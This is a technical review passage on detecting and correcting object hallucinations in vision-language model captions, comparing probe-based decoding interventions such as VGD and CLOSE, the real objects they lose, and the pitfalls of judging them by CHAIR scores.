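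Duan and colleagues chose the least confident word because they observed that low confidence often precedes hallucinations. But in their measurements on MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence among the words preceding an object in its sentence averaged higher for hallucinated objects (0.39) than for truthful ones (0.31), and the other two models showed the same pattern. Stepping back to a low-confidence word may still work, simply because the model has a plausible alternative there.

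### Replacing a token or weakening attention heads

UniProbe rejects the flagged token and samples another, leaving earlier tokens unchanged. Samuel and colleagues report up to 55% fewer object hallucinations and only slightly slower generation.

*VIB-Probe* uses the gradients of its risk score to find the attention heads that most influence hallucination, then suppresses them during generation. This changes the model's computation directly, so the output doesn't need to be rewritten afterwards. However, a head that contributes to hallucinations may also have other functions, such as tracking what the caption has already mentioned, and suppressing it could disrupt them.

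Zohrabi and colleagues measured this kind of side effect with an attention intervention on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Over 500 captions, the share of redundant word pairs rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the average length of the longest repeated stretch grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. In one caption, the model started describing a dish of rice and then kept repeating "rice pilaf with rice". They did not test *VIB-Probe*, so its side effects may be smaller. CHAIR would not detect such repetition, because repeating a real object is not a hallucination.

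### Rolling back and banning the word

A system can also discard the flagged word, block the model from writing it again, and continue the caption. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD). Its detector uses attention and output confidence rather than hidden states. For each head, it measures attention to the image and to the first token of the sequence, which tends to receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. A sparse logistic regression, trained on about 4,000 mentions with CHAIR labels, turns these numbers into a risk score.

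If the risk exceeds a threshold, VGD removes the object word and everything after it from the model's stored computation, sets the probability of the word and its synonyms to zero, and resumes generating from that point. Yang and colleagues choose the threshold based on the share of mentions of objects actually in the image that it accepts on separate labelled captions.

At the 90% setting, the share of COCO captions with a hallucination fell from 50.0% to 34.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the captions stayed about 101 words long. On AMBER, the share with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 19.1%, while the share of annotated objects mentioned barely changed, from 51.0% to 50.8%. A false alarm does less harm here than in the deletion method, because the model can mention another real object instead. But the harm varies by model, and for Qwen2-VL-7B the same setting lowered the share of annotated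 objects mentioned on AMBER from 68.4% to 55.6%.

The gain was smaller on NoCaps, an image set with a wider range of objects. Yang and colleagues reused the LLaVA detector and threshold without refitting them. Among the captions they could check, the share that named an object human checkers had found absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. These captions average only 12 words, so they contain few objects to correct. The system intervened in 661 of 4,500 captions, and generation took 1.61 times as long as usual.

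CLOSE uses the same basic procedure, but its score depends mostly on self-asking and only partly on the hidden-state scorer, so its results cannot be attributed to the probe alone. Wang and Lai set the share of mentions to refuse instead of a fixed threshold, and the system compares each new score with those it has stored. A fixed threshold would not carry over between models. To refuse 35% of mentions by self-asking, the system would have to refuse those with a yes probability below 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but below 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

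After the first refusal in a sentence, CLOSE goes back to the refused word. After the second to fourth, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase, so that leftover words such as "a small wooden" do not force the model to name another object. From the fifth refusal on, it ends the sentence early or deletes it. In a test on 100 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left 9 hallucinations, compared with 40 when the system removed only a single word after each refusal. But it kept fewer real objects, 211 instead of 232.

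### The price in real objects

Wang and Lai ran CLOSE on LLaVA-1.5-7B at four refusal rates. As the rate rose, more real objects were lost for each hallucination removed. The counts are for 500 COCO images, with each kind of object counted once per caption. The last column gives the number of additional real objects lost for each additional hallucination removed, compared with the row above.

| Share refused | Hallucinated objects | Real objects | Real objects lost per hallucination removed |
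|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 1,232 | – |
| 20% | 183 | 1,198 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 92 | 1,103 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 35 | 970 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 826 | 9.0 |

The first step, refusing 20% of mentions, removes more than half of the hallucinations and less than 3% of the real objects. The figure for real objects is net, because the system removed 50 and the rewritten text introduced 16 others. The last step, from 40% to 50%, removes another 16 hallucinations and 144 real objects.

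Most of this is due to the base rate of hallucination. About 26% of the objects in the original captions are hallucinated, so even if a perfect detector had to refuse 50% of objects, nearly half of those it refused would be real. For the same reason, a model that hallucinates less needs a lower refusal rate.

The right rate also depends on what the caption is for. For someone who wants a general description of a kitchen, the 20% setting is clearly better. The 50% setting might suit a system that acts on every object in the caption, if missing a third of the real objects does no harm.

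The complete CLOSE system adds little running time, taking 1.18 to 1.20 times as long as ordinary generation at these four settings. The hidden-state scorer alone took 1.06 times as long at the 20% setting, and self-asking alone took 1.14 times as long.

### How models get round a ban

Banning a word does not remove the model's tendency to write it, and Wang and Lai found that models often write the banned object in another form. They misspell it ("banannas"), split it ("hand bag"), join it with punctuation ("toilet.paper") or switch to another language. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B caption, the system banned "bowl" and the model wrote "bowel", then "bowels" in a later sentence. Before Wang and Lai also banned letters outside the English alphabet, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a banned object in Chinese in 83 of its captions for 1,004 AMBER images.

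CLOSE looks for these forms with spelling rules and a large table of related words. In tests on four sets of 100 captions, refused objects reappeared in 5 captions with this recognition step on and in 49 with it off. But an early version of the step wrongly treated "motorcycle" as another word for "bicycle", and Wang and Lai had to remove 180 entries by hand.

A model can also replace the rejected object with a different false one. In one kitchen scene, CLOSE rejected "toaster", then "oven", then "microwave", and the model wrote "blender" instead. The photograph had no blender either, but neither CLOSE nor CHAIR checks for that word, so the caption counts as fully corrected.

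To see how often this happens, Wang and Lai extended their check of the nouns in Qwen3-VL-8B's AMBER captions to captions written with CLOSE. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the nouns in two passes without being told which system had written each caption, and a noun counted as hallucinated or real only if both passes agreed. CLOSE refused 35% of the mentions it checked.

| Objects the system checks | Hallucinations in AMBER's vocabulary | Hallucinations outside it | Real objects |
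|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 | 5,750 |
| AMBER's vocabulary | 0 | 210 | 4,940 |
| Over 21,000 concrete nouns | 2 | 7 | 4,346 |

The system removed every hallucination within AMBER's vocabulary, but hallucinations outside it rose by 57 (95% interval 29 to 85), an increase that an evaluation limited to that vocabulary would miss. The total therefore fell by only a third, from 312 to 210. Checking a much larger list of nouns reduced the total to 9, but the captions then contained 24% fewer real objects than the originals.

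The larger list covers only objects. If the system refuses "spoon" but the model calls the white mug red, neither the judge nor CHAIR will detect the colour error.

### Why a lower CHAIR score does not validate the probe

An intervention can lower CHAIR even if its detector uses no information from the photograph. If a caption contains one hallucinated object and a system deletes half of all objects at random, the caption becomes free of hallucinations half the time, so the share of captions with a hallucination falls. The share of object mentions that are hallucinated stays about the same, but it also falls if the system instead deletes the last objects in each caption, because those are more often hallucinated.

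Shorter captions have a similar effect. OWL, a method that adjusts attention during generation, has the same share of hallucinated mentions on AMBER (4.4%) as VGD at its 90% setting. But OWL's captions mention only 34.9% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.8% for VGD. On NoCaps, OWL left 174 captions empty and therefore free of hallucinations.

HaloProbe's results show how much a position rule might contribute. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed the detailed attention features but kept position and repetition, deletion still lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucination from 51.6% to 20.0%, close to the full detector's 17.6%. When they kept the attention features and instead removed position, repetition and whether the mention was the first, the share fell only to 37.4%. They did not report how many real objects each version deleted, so the version without the detailed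 attention features may have reached 20.0% by deleting more of them.

The threshold also matters. When Duan and colleagues moved TruthPrInt's detector between layers at their default threshold, 24.2% of MiniGPT-4 captions contained a hallucination at layer 12, 10.4% at layer 14, 15.4% at layer 16 and 10.0% at layer 18. Detection quality is unlikely to vary this much between nearby layers. A detector trained on another layer may simply give higher scores and so flag more words.

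A fairer test keeps the intervention and the false-alarm rate fixed and changes only the detector. Yang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, setting each detector to accept 90% of real mentions in the calibration data:

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Captions with a hallucination | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Output confidence | 0.702 | 35.8% | 51.3% |
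| Also attention to the first token | 0.887 | 25.5% | 47.7% |
| Also attention to the image | 0.892 | 20.2% | 47.0% |
| The same inputs, with sparse weights | 0.935 | 19.1% | 50.8% |

Rolling back on output confidence had almost no effect, so the improvement in the last row depends on the detector. AUROC is a poor guide to the size of that improvement. Adding attention to the image raised AUROC by only 0.005 but cut the share of captions with a hallucination by another five points. Yang and colleagues explain that a detector's usefulness depends on errors near the threshold and on what the model writes after a rollback, since it may replace a hallucinated spoon with a hallucinated fork.

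The closest comparison for hidden states comes from CLOSE, which tested self-asking with and without a hidden-state scorer. At a 20% refusal rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, self-asking alone left 210 hallucinations and 1,176 real objects in the captions. Adding the scorer reduced hallucinations to 183 and raised real objects to 1,198, a combination that deleting more text could not produce. The scorer alone did worse than self-asking on both counts, leaving 223 hallucinations and 1,151 real objects. At a 50% refusal rate, adding the scorer to self-asking removed only 4 more hallucinations and saved 5 more real objects.
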